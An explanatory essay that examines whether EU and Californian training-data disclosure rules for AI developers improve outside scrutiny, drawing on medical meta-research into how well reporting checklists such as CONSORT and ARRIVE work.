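# Do mandated disclosure rules improve outside scrutiny of AI training?

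## What do the disclosure rules require, and what would count as better scrutiny?

Training-data disclosure rules legally require AI developers to publish a description of the data used to train their models. The European Union has applied such a rule since 2 August 2025 as part of its AI Act, and California has applied one, AB 2013, since 1 January 2026. Developers comply with either rule by writing and posting a training-data summary that names some data sources and describes the rest in general terms.

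Supporters of these laws expect outsiders to use the summaries to check developers' work. Medicine's experience with a similar remedy provides a way to judge that expectation. In the 1990s, medical journals began telling researchers to follow reporting guidelines, which are checklists of the methods and results that a study report must describe. Researchers in meta-research, the study of how scientists do, report and check their work, have since measured what the checklists achieved.

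### How developers train a large model

A large language model is a program that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training.

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes a loss, which is the average over all positions of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The value of −log p is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The software adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Most of the text comes from the web, and the rest includes books, scientific papers and code. Developers first filter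 out duplicates, spam and other unwanted material, and decide how heavily to weight each source, so two developers with the same list of sources can end up with quite different training sets.

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it receives and is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers make it more useful through post-training. They first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, often written by paid contractors. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The ratings may come from people, another AI model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Post-training strongly influences what the model refuses, how it treats its users and which shortcuts it takes.

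Synthetic data, which is material generated by an AI model and then used for training, can enter at any point. In distillation, a common case, the developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Faults in the older model can then pass to the newer one through text that no crawler collected. Someone looking for the cause of a model's bad behaviour might therefore have to examine web pages, filters, contractors' answers, scoring procedures or a different model.

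### What a reporting guideline is

The best-known reporting guideline is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. It covers randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. An international group of trial specialists and journal editors published it in 1996, and revisions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The latest version has 30 items.

One item in the 2010 version requires authors to report the "method used to generate the random allocation sequence". If a doctor can foresee which treatment the next patient will get, the doctor can steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour, making it look better than it is. A computer-generated sequence prevents this if it is properly hidden, but assigning patients by alternate days of the week does not. Some researchers have called that "randomised" too, so a reader can tell which method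 was used only if the paper names it.

ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) serves the same purpose for animal studies. A British government-backed centre for reducing the use of animals in research led its development, and it was first published in 2010 with 20 items. The 2020 revision lists ten items as essential, including sample size, randomisation and blinding (keeping the people who measure the results unaware of which treatment each animal received).

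These documents govern only how researchers describe their work. A team that assigned patients by alternate days, for example, satisfies the relevant CONSORT item by saying so. Completeness of reporting, the share of required items that a report describes adequately, therefore does not measure whether the researchers did the work well, but a full report helps readers judge that. For this reason, CONSORT's compilers favoured details whose absence was associated with biased results in earlier research, or without which readers could not assess the trial at all.

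### The EU template

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose AI models must use an official form to tell the public what content they trained on, in a summary that is "sufficiently detailed". A provider is the company or body that places a model on the market, and a general-purpose model can serve many different tasks. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the official interpretation of the law, and followed a consultation with more than 430 responses. Providers that release their models for anyone to download under an open licence must also fill in the form, although the Act excuses them from some other paperwork.

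According to Recital 107, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. The European Commission adds that the summary may also benefit people whose personal data was used in training, companies that build products on the model, competitors, and researchers, whom it may help to assess the risks and harms that come with the data. But the Commission made specifics compulsory only where someone needs them to exercise a legal right. CONSORT uses a different principle to select what must be reported, and a form designed to expose faults in training would probably have included different questions.

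The need to protect trade secrets also limited the required detail. Recital 107 requires a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the European Commission set a different level of detail for each type of source, with the most for data that is already public.

Section 1 of the template covers general information. The provider identifies itself, the exact version of the model and any earlier model it derives from. The provider then ticks a size band for each type of data, based on the amount left after filtering.

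| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

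The upper limit of the middle band for text is ten thousand times the lower limit. Providers may give an approximate figure in another unit instead. They also describe the kinds of content and the languages, and state the latest month in which they collected data. The Commission deliberately did not require them to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

Section 2 lists the sources, beginning with public datasets that are free to download. The provider must name and link every "large" one, but need only describe the smaller ones in general terms. A dataset is large if, for any type of data in it, it exceeds 3% of all the publicly available data of that type used in training, so at most 33 datasets can pass the threshold for any one type. The provider may not split a dataset to stay under the threshold. A provider that took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets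 could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed, about as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its leading model of 2020.

Providers have to disclose less about private data. A provider that has commercially licensed material from rightsholders ticks "yes" and marks the type of data, but it need not name the publisher or archive. The European Commission reasons that those rightsholders already know about the use because they signed the contract. The provider must name private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, only if their use is publicly known or the provider chooses to reveal it. Otherwise, a general description is enough.

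The rules require more detail about data that the provider scraped from the web. The provider must name its crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, and describe their purpose and how they treat paywalls and the files in which site owners tell crawlers to keep out. It must also give the period of collection, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of all domain names by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A large provider that scraped text from two million domains would list 200,000 and leave out 1.8 million. Because domains are ranked by volume, the listed 10% may well contain most of the text, but a small specialist forum could easily be left out. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer enquiries about unlisted domains from rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest.

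Another limit is that the domain list covers only what the provider's own crawlers gathered, or crawlers working on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit, counts as a public dataset under the template. A provider that took its web text from there must name the snapshot if it is large enough, but need not list its domains. An outsider can download the snapshot but cannot tell from the form which parts the provider kept after filtering. At most, the provider must indicate its "general approach" to selecting them.

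A short section covers user data. The provider answers yes or no to two questions: whether it trained on people's interactions with its AI model, and whether it trained on data from its other services, such as email or social media. If so, it describes those services in general terms. The questions don't cover data that a business customer supplies to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

In the synthetic data section, the provider states whether it trained the model on the outputs of another AI model, and names that model if it is on the market. For unreleased models, including its own, the provider gives other information, including a general description of their training data if this is known and somebody's rights might depend on it. Using AI to clean or label data does not count for this section. In a separate section, the provider gives a narrative description of all other data,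 such as digitised books, datasets labelled by paid workers and human feedback for reinforcement learning.

The European Commission says a summary must cover all stages "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". In practice, much of post-training belongs under synthetic data and the residual section, where the form requires the least detail. No field covers the scoring procedure in reinforcement learning, so a provider can describe where its human feedback came from without disclosing what it rewarded.

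In Section 3, on data processing, the provider explains how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. It also describes in general terms its measures against illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The template's examples of these measures are blacklists, keywords and automatic classifiers. The provider doesn't have to say how much it removed or how well the filters worked, and the section doesn't cover choices made to improve the model's abilities.

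### Dates, penalties and the confidential file

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the EU market from that day. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must disclose and justify those gaps. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026. A provider that continues training a model already on the market must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference.

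The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can demand corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission states that the office will supervise compliance without checking whether a provider used particular works or content. A summary with a missing section is therefore much easier to catch than a complete-looking one that omits a source.

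Besides the public summary, Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The authorities must keep it confidential. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and biases. The documentation must also describe the training methods, the main design choices and what the provider designed the model to optimise. It is far closer than the public summary to what an investigator would want. Providers of openly licensed models don't have to prepare it unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. Article 53 gives outside auditors, meaning people who examine a model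 or its training but aren't employed by its developer, no right to see the documentation.

### California's AB 2013

The governor of California signed AB 2013 on 28 September 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) runs to three pages and has no official form. It applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio and the like, if Californians can use them and the developer released them on or after 1 January 2022. It makes no difference whether users pay. Before making such a system available, or a substantially modified version of it, the developer must post documentation on its website that includes a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The summary has to address twelve topics:

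- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the datasets further the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges are acceptable, and their types
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
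- the period of collection, and the dates on which the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Systems that serve only security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available solely to a federal entity are exempt.

As written, the Californian duty is in some ways wider than the European one. It has no 3% threshold below which a developer may leave a dataset unnamed. It also defines training to include testing and validating, so it covers the data used to evaluate a model as well as the data the model learned from. How much this matters depends on the term "high-level", which the statute does not define, as the lawyer Warrington Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. A developer may read the term as permission to describe all its data in a few broad categories.

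Lawmakers had considered requiring more detail. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) analyses the June 2024 draft, which would have required the format of the data points with sample values, a description of any cleaning, and the dates of first and last use. The enacted law requires only the types of data points, whether the data was cleaned and why, and the dates of first use. Sample values would have shown readers at least a little of the data itself. Industry groups opposed the draft. A coalition including TechNet objected to burdens on low-risk systems, and Chamber of Progress warned that disclosure could expose business strategies and that the open-ended list left companies unsure what to publish.

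Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, presented it as a consumer measure, saying people could use the summaries to decide whether to trust a system, compare it with others or work around its shortcomings. The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected more, including help in finding biases and other causes of bad outputs.

AB 2013 specifies no enforcer or penalty. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an Assembly committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and that the state Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce compliance with AB 2013. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only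 if they have lost money or property, which would be hard to show if the violation were a vague summary.

### xAI's challenge in court

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in late December 2025, just before the law took effect. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court to suspend enforcement while the case went on. It argued that the law was unconstitutional because forced disclosure of its datasets would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and because the statute was too vague to follow. xAI also argued that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals lack, that consumers care how a model performs and not what went into it, and that only competitors would benefit from the summaries.

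Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech. Under the test Bernal applied, the state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a description of the datasets, but allowed that further litigation might demonstrate "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries for important consumer decisionmaking". The judge also thought the list of topics was probably not too vague. The ruling decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and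 left open the factual question of whether the summaries are useful.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court heard argument on 18 November 2026 and, according to Popular AI, had published no decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the original case during the appeal, but developers must still publish the required disclosures. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

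Several groups have filed briefs in support of California. The brief most relevant to scrutiny came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a number of AI researchers. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. They added that undisclosed data can conceal illegal material and benchmark contamination, where a test's questions or answers appear in the training data and the model's score therefore overstates its ability. Undisclosed data can hide such things, but a summary of the kind these laws require would not necessarily reveal them.

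### Six steps from rule to correction

A rule improves scrutiny only if the legal duty to disclose leads, through six steps, to someone fixing a fault. Each step has a counterpart in medicine.

1. The developer publishes the document. A trial report in a drawer helps nobody, and neither does a summary that the developer never posts.
2. The document is complete, in that it covers everything the rule requires.
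3. It is true. The trial ran as the authors describe it; the developer used the sources it lists and left out none that it had to list.
4. It contains information that bears on the flaw. If the fault in a trial lies in how doctors assigned patients, the report must describe the assignment. If the fault in a model lies in one dataset, the summary must identify that dataset or at least point towards it.
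5. Someone able to check it does so. That person needs skill, time and a reason to look, and often needs access to the underlying data or to the model.
6. The finding leads to a correction. A journal retracts a paper or doctors change a treatment; a developer removes data, retrains a model or withdraws an inflated score, whether by choice or because a regulator or court insists.

A summary can be complete by the template's standard and still omit the information relevant to finding a particular fault. Suppose a provider takes 12 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, including a 40-billion-token forum archive full of encouragement to self-harm. The archive makes up a third of one per cent of that text, far below the 3% threshold. The provider can publish on time and fill in every field truthfully, and the archive's name will still not appear.

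Moderate losses at each step compound into a large overall loss. If each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time, given success at the steps before it, about one flaw in four would be corrected (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). The real rates surely differ from step to step, and nobody has measured most of them for AI. But because losses compound, a rise in completeness alone cannot establish that scrutiny has improved, even though completeness is the easiest thing to count and what meta-researchers have counted most.

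Lawmakers also have more control over some steps than others. They can order publication, specify the contents of a form, and punish false statements, but the threat of punishment deters only if someone other than the author can check that a disclosure is complete and true. They cannot make a capable outsider take an interest. Some flaws are also harder to see in a list of sources than others. An illegal image can be found by searching the dataset. An alignment-relevant flaw is a feature of the data or the reward that leads a model to pursue aims or show behaviour its developers did not intend, and it may lie in how thousands of harmless-looking examples were scored.

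Outsiders already find faults without summaries, by prompting models, searching public datasets, reading leaked documents and obtaining records in lawsuits. A discovery therefore counts in favour of a disclosure rule only if the summary made it possible, quicker or cheaper.

Disclosure might also improve training even if nobody outside reads it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes researchers who hold that documenting a dataset makes its builders reflect on their decisions, and a developer that knows it will have to name a dubious dataset may quietly drop it. This would be self-correction rather than scrutiny, and evidence for it would have to come from what developers changed before publishing. Fear of exposure also gives a developer little reason to drop a dataset that falls below the naming threshold or that it expects nobody to look up.

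## Do mandates make medical researchers report their methods more fully?

Reports of clinical trials are fuller than they were before CONSORT, but they still leave out a lot, including important details. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to score 21,041 trial reports against the CONSORT checklist. Reports published before 1990 met 27% of the items, those from the 1990s met 34%, and those published since 2010 met 57%. Only 16% of all the reports described how the researchers hid each upcoming treatment assignment from the people enrolling patients (allocation concealment), and only 2% stated where to find the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial. These figures are approximate. Human reviewers checked a sample of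 the model's decisions and judged 81% of them correct and another 10% partly correct.

Journals' rules may not have caused the rise, since scientific training and readers' expectations may have changed over the same decades. A better test is to compare papers that faced different rules in the same years, ideally with researchers assigning the papers to rules at random. Researchers have made such comparisons for policies ranging from a sentence in a journal's instructions to a specialist who reads each manuscript and asks for whatever is missing.

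### Guidelines that journals recommend

A guideline that nobody enforces may change very little. TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline for papers on AI models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compares 214 orthopaedic surgery abstracts on such models from before the guideline with 308 from the 18 months after it. No abstract in either group met all four criteria examined. The share that gave both the number of participants and the number of outcome events rose from 33% to 40%, which could easily be due to chance. However, 18 months is a short time, and an abstract has little room for detail.

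*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a review of whether trials are reported more fully in journals that endorse the CONSORT guideline. The review was for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and covered 50 earlier evaluations of 16,604 trials. Twenty-nine of the evaluations could be used to compare endorsing and non-endorsing journals on 27 outcomes: 22 checklist items, four details of blinding and a total score. Reporting was more complete in endorsing journals on 25 outcomes. The difference was statistically significant on five, at a strict threshold that chance alone would cross one time in a hundred.

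Allocation concealment, one of the five, had a relative risk of 1.81, meaning the share of reports describing it was 81% higher in endorsing journals. If 20% of reports in other journals described it, about 36% of those in endorsing journals would. The 99% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.25 to 2.61. Reports in endorsing journals were also more likely to describe how researchers generated the random sequence and chose the sample size. They were no more likely to describe the treatments or who was eligible to take part.

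None of these evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have more staff, tougher reviewers or more experienced authors, any of which could lead to fuller reporting. Turner and colleagues rated the validity of many evaluations as low or unclear. Three of the review's five authors led the group that produces CONSORT.

It is also hard to tell what endorsement involved. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser if it had published a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT in its instructions or required authors to submit a checklist. They could not find out how editors enforced any of this. Many journals do not require authors to follow CONSORT. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* found that only six of 43 journals did.

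Even a requirement may not help much. *The reporting of CONSORT items and key feasibility elements* examines small preliminary trials in hip and knee replacement. After adjustment for other differences between the papers, the share of CONSORT items met was 1.4 percentage points lower in journals that mandated CONSORT than in other journals (95% confidence interval from 7.9 points lower to 5.0 points higher). This comparison was also observational and covered only one area of surgery.

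### Checklists that nobody checks

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on required checklists at PLOS ONE, a large online journal. Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to normal handling or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. The journal told authors in the checklist group that their paper could not advance until they listed the page addressing each item. If no checklist arrived, the journal asked once more and then let the paper proceed anyway. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the experiment.

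The journal accepted 340 papers from the control group and 332 from the checklist group, or 672 in all. (The abstract gives 762, apparently with two digits swapped.) Trained assessors who didn't know which group each paper was in scored the papers on 38 subitems. No paper satisfied every subitem relevant to it. The median paper satisfied 36.8% of the subitems relevant to it in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group.

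Only one subitem improved by more than chance could explain. The share of papers that adequately described the animals' living conditions, such as lighting, temperature and food, rose from 52% to 74%. An author can add these details in a sentence or two without admitting to a weakness in the experiment. The request did little to improve reporting of the four items that matter most for judging bias: whether the researchers assigned animals at random, whether they measured results blind, how they chose the sample size and whether they excluded any animals. Five control papers and three checklist papers reported all four.

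The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. Its designers aimed for enough papers to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in a single subitem, so the trial could have missed smaller gains. In an unplanned analysis, 42% of papers in the checklist group stated whether assignment was random, compared with 29% in the control group. But the request also increased the median time that papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

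Some authors complete a checklist without checking it carefully against their paper. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually…*, picked 12 trials at random from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a specialised version of CONSORT, such as the one for trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, but all six teams submitted the standard version. For the six trials with the right checklist, the researchers compared the checklist with the published paper on six core items. Only one paper matched its checklist on every item.

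In one mismatch, researchers marked allocation concealment as reported. They wrote in their paper that they had made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and "picked blindly" for each participant. A reader cannot tell from this whether anyone could have known or changed the order before the participant started.

Twelve papers are too few to estimate how often checklists are wrong. Blanco and colleagues also counted some fairly mild problems as mismatches, including cases where authors gave the wrong location for information that was in the paper. Still, the study shows that a completed checklist is poor evidence of a complete paper. The researchers suspect that authors misread some items and that a completed form falsely reassures editors. A completed EU template could give people the same false reassurance.

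### Reminders and writing aids

Asking peer reviewers to look for missing items would be an easy way to enforce reporting guidelines, because reviewers already read manuscripts closely. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. They emailed reviewers a list of ten important and often neglected items, with a short explanation of each, and asked them to request anything that was missing. Reviewers of the control manuscripts received only the journal's usual instructions.

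The first trial, at seven journals, covered reports of trial results. Among the 243 published papers analysed, those whose reviewers got the email adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items on average, against 66.6% in the control group. The second trial covered trial protocols at BMJ Open, a general medical journal, and used items from SPIRIT, the equivalent of CONSORT for protocols. In the 178 published protocols, the averages were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

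Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers have little time for extra tasks, and that experts in a medical subject may know no more about reporting guidelines than the authors do. Reviewers may also have asked for the missing details, and the authors didn't supply them. The published papers can't show whether reviewers asked.

Other researchers have tried to help authors earlier, while they are still writing. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates…*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave half of their participants a Word template with the relevant guideline items built into each section, and recommended a guideline to the other half. Of 130 authors, only 37 sent back a finished manuscript. Those with the template fully reported 57% of the items and the others 50%, a difference that could be due to chance in a group this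 small. The researchers had wanted 206 participants, so the trial doesn't settle whether templates help.

Earlier results were mixed. Struthers and colleagues describe a 2015 trial in which a CONSORT-based writing tool, COBWEB, improved the work of students who wrote up parts of a trial in a supervised session. A related tool, WebCONSORT, had no such effect when given to authors who had already submitted papers to one of 46 journals. In a small pilot study, Struthers and colleagues compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors completed a checklist at submission. Only five authors added anything to their methods section.

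### The checklist at the Nature journals

The Nature journals introduced a stricter policy in May 2013. Researchers revising a life science paper had to complete a checklist stating whether they had taken certain precautions against bias and where the paper described them. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change, and matches each with a paper on a similar topic from another publisher.

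Before the change, none of 203 Nature papers on animal experiments reported all four key items on randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did. (The abstract gives the second total as 181, but the percentage and the table of results fit 189.) In other publishers' journals, one of 164 papers reported all four before the change and one of 189 did afterwards.

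Researchers could comply by reporting that they had not taken a precaution. The share of Nature papers reporting that researchers worked blind rose from 4% to 23%. Among the remaining papers, the share that acknowledged a lack of blinding rose from 2% to 55%. Reporting on sample sizes followed a similar pattern. Of the later papers, 15% reported a calculation, and 58% of the rest mentioned that there had been none. Most of the improvement therefore came from disclosing weaknesses, which lets readers treat an unblinded measurement with more caution. The experiments themselves improved much less than the completeness of the reporting.

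Reporting all four items is a high standard. If reporting one item were independent of reporting the others, about 95% of papers would have to report each item for 80% to report all four. The researchers had set 80% as the target, and the Nature journals fell far short of it despite putting considerable effort into the checklist and into working with authors.

The study didn't randomly assign papers to the policy, so it can't establish that the policy caused the improvement. The comparison with matched papers makes it less likely that a general trend in animal research explains the change. The researchers never saw the checklists that authors submitted, so they couldn't tell whether editors had let incomplete checklists through or had judged the papers more generously than the assessors did. Results were much weaker for laboratory experiments without live animals, where only 3% of papers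 reported all four items after the policy changed.

### A specialist who asks for changes

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested the effect of having someone check the paper, using 24 trial reports that BMJ Open had sent out for peer review. For 12 of the manuscripts, a doctoral student who specialised in reporting guidelines used the CONSORT checklist submitted with the manuscript to look up eight core items in the text. He then wrote a report listing each gap, with a specific request and an example of good wording, and the editor sent it to the authors with the reviews. The other 12 manuscripts had also been submitted with a checklist but had only the usual peer review, so the two groups differed only in the added check.

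After revision, the manuscripts that the specialist had checked adequately reported 7.0 of the eight items on average, and the others 5.7. Adjusted for how complete the first versions were, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Authors revised nine manuscripts in each group. Six of the nine that the specialist had checked reached the maximum score. Only one manuscript in the control group had the maximum score, and it had reached that score before peer review.

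Each check took 87 minutes on average. It did not delay the authors' revisions or lead to more rejections.

The trial was very small, with only 24 manuscripts. The journal rejected six of them after review, so there were no revised versions to score and the researchers had to estimate scores for them. Without those six, the difference was larger, at 1.75 items. Under the least favourable assumptions about them, it almost disappeared, at 0.03, but those assumptions are extreme because they require all three rejected control papers to have earned perfect scores after revision. The assessors scored only the eight items that the specialist had checked, so the trial did not measure the effect on the rest of the checklist.

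Blanco and colleagues also cite a dental journal where reporting improved markedly once editors took part in checking, although that was not a randomised trial. In a randomised trial from 2011, a statistician gave each manuscript an additional review against the relevant guideline. Blanco and colleagues call its effect slightly positive and smaller than its designers had expected, but Speich and colleagues cite the same trial alongside Blanco's as showing a strong improvement. Blanco and colleagues' more cautious reading seems safer, since one of them, Erik Cobo, led the 2011 trial and they had every reason to present it favourably.

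### Does checking explain the difference?

The randomised results are easier to compare when converted into the share of required items that a paper adequately reported. The comparison is still rough, because the trials used different items and journals.

| Policy | Trial | Papers analysed | Without the policy | With the policy | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
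| Checklist requested, not checked | Hair and colleagues | 672 | 36.8% (median) | 39.5% (median) | 2.7 (not given) |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial results | Speich and colleagues | 243 | 66.6% | 69.3% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reminder to reviewers of protocols | Speich and colleagues | 178 | 45.6% | 46.1% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Writing template | Struthers and colleagues | 37 | 50% | 57% | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |
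| Specialist check with specific requests | Blanco and colleagues (2020) | 24 | 71% | 88% | 18 (4 to 32), adjusted for first versions |

The most obvious interpretation is that authors report more when someone compares their paper with the checklist and asks for what is missing, although the studies also differ in other ways.

One is the prestige of the journal, since authors may take more trouble over a paper for a famous one. Speich and colleagues did find better reporting in journals whose articles other researchers cite more often, but their reminders made no clear difference in those journals either. The Nature journals were just as prestigious before 2013, yet none of the papers on animal experiments from that period reported all four key items. The most direct comparison is within BMJ Open, where reminders to reviewers failed but the specialist's requests appeared to work. Prestige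 may still make a demand more effective, because authors have more to lose by ignoring it.

Chance is harder to dismiss, because the largest improvement in the table comes from the smallest trial, and small trials are more likely to produce exaggerated results. The confidence intervals for the specialist and the reminders overlap between about 4 and 8 points, so the data are compatible with a benefit of around 5 points from either. The modest effect in the 2011 trial also suggests that the true benefit of a specialist may be smaller than 18 points.

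A third possibility is that authors cope better with shorter lists. Hair and colleagues assessed 38 subitems, the specialist checked eight, and the Nature study focused on four. But Speich and colleagues asked reviewers about only ten items and saw no improvement. The PLOS ONE results also include the four items in the Nature study, and just 1% of papers in the checklist group reported all of them, compared with 16% at the Nature journals. The assessors in the two studies answered different sets of questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A short list probably matters more for the checker, because if eight items take 87 minutes, a full CONSORT checklist would take a large part of a working day.

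Besides checking papers, the specialist told authors exactly what to add, and his requests arrived with the editor's decision, when authors had a strong reason to cooperate. The trial can't separate the effects of checking, specific requests and timing. Timing alone is probably not enough, since WebCONSORT also reached authors when they were revising their papers and had no effect. Checking followed by specific requests is the best-supported explanation for the pattern, although the size of the effect is very uncertain.

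The AI Office could do something similar with training-data summaries, and unlike a journal editor, it can back its requests with fines. But the specialist at BMJ Open checked only whether a description was there. He did not visit the hospital or inspect the trial's records to see whether it was true. An official who reads a training-data summary without access to the data can't verify it either.

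### Why authors leave things out

*What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (Harwood, Albury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies in which researchers described their experience of using reporting guidelines. The literature search dates from December 2021, and nearly all the authors belong to the EQUATOR Network, which promotes such guidelines. Only seven of the studies reported which countries their participants came from. The review is therefore better at identifying why researchers do or don't follow guidelines than at showing how common each reason is.

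One reason was that researchers misunderstood the guidelines. Some ignored items they did not understand, and others thought they had complied when they had not. In one study, participants said they had fully used an item from a guideline on improving the quality of care, but their manuscripts often didn't match what its developers intended. Many researchers could not tell which items applied to their work, and some used only the checklist without reading the longer document explaining it. These findings support the suspicion that many of the mismatches Blanco and colleagues found in 2018 were honest mistakes.

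Another obstacle was that following a guideline takes time and makes a paper longer, sometimes beyond the journal's word limit. Some authors reported that editors, reviewers or co-authors had asked them to remove required details. The benefits go largely to other people, such as those who later combine the results of many trials, and participants cared more about immediate benefits to themselves.

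Some authors also worried about how readers would judge them if they openly reported that they had not done something. Yet many authors at the Nature journals did disclose missing precautions. Authors may find it easier to say they did not work blind when a form requires every author to answer that question directly. AI developers have similar reasons to stay silent about an embarrassing dataset, and disclosure also carries legal and commercial risks for them.

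Some researchers said they were more willing to comply if they expected the journal to enforce the checklist. One had never heard of an editor or reviewer challenging an author's claim to have met every item, and called the checklist "additional administrative busywork".

### Automated checking

Most journals will not pay to check every paper if each check takes 87 minutes. Language models could make checking much cheaper, and several groups have tested whether the models are accurate enough, with mixed results so far.

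Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three models the same 20 published trials and the same instructions. The average compliance score was 81% from ChatGPT-4o, 64% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' ratings matched almost completely on whether a paper explained its background and aims. They differed most on details that call for judgement, such as whether a paper explained why the trial stopped. No human scored the papers, so the study can't show which model was most accurate.

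Missing information is especially hard to check because the checker has to decide whether it should have been reported. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) found that models could not reliably detect omissions. They often classified information as "not applicable" when it should have been reported but wasn't, especially changes to a trial's methods or outcomes. The model that Srinivasan and colleagues used made the opposite mistake on similar items, marking changes as unreported when there had been none. The team dropped four such items from its analysis.

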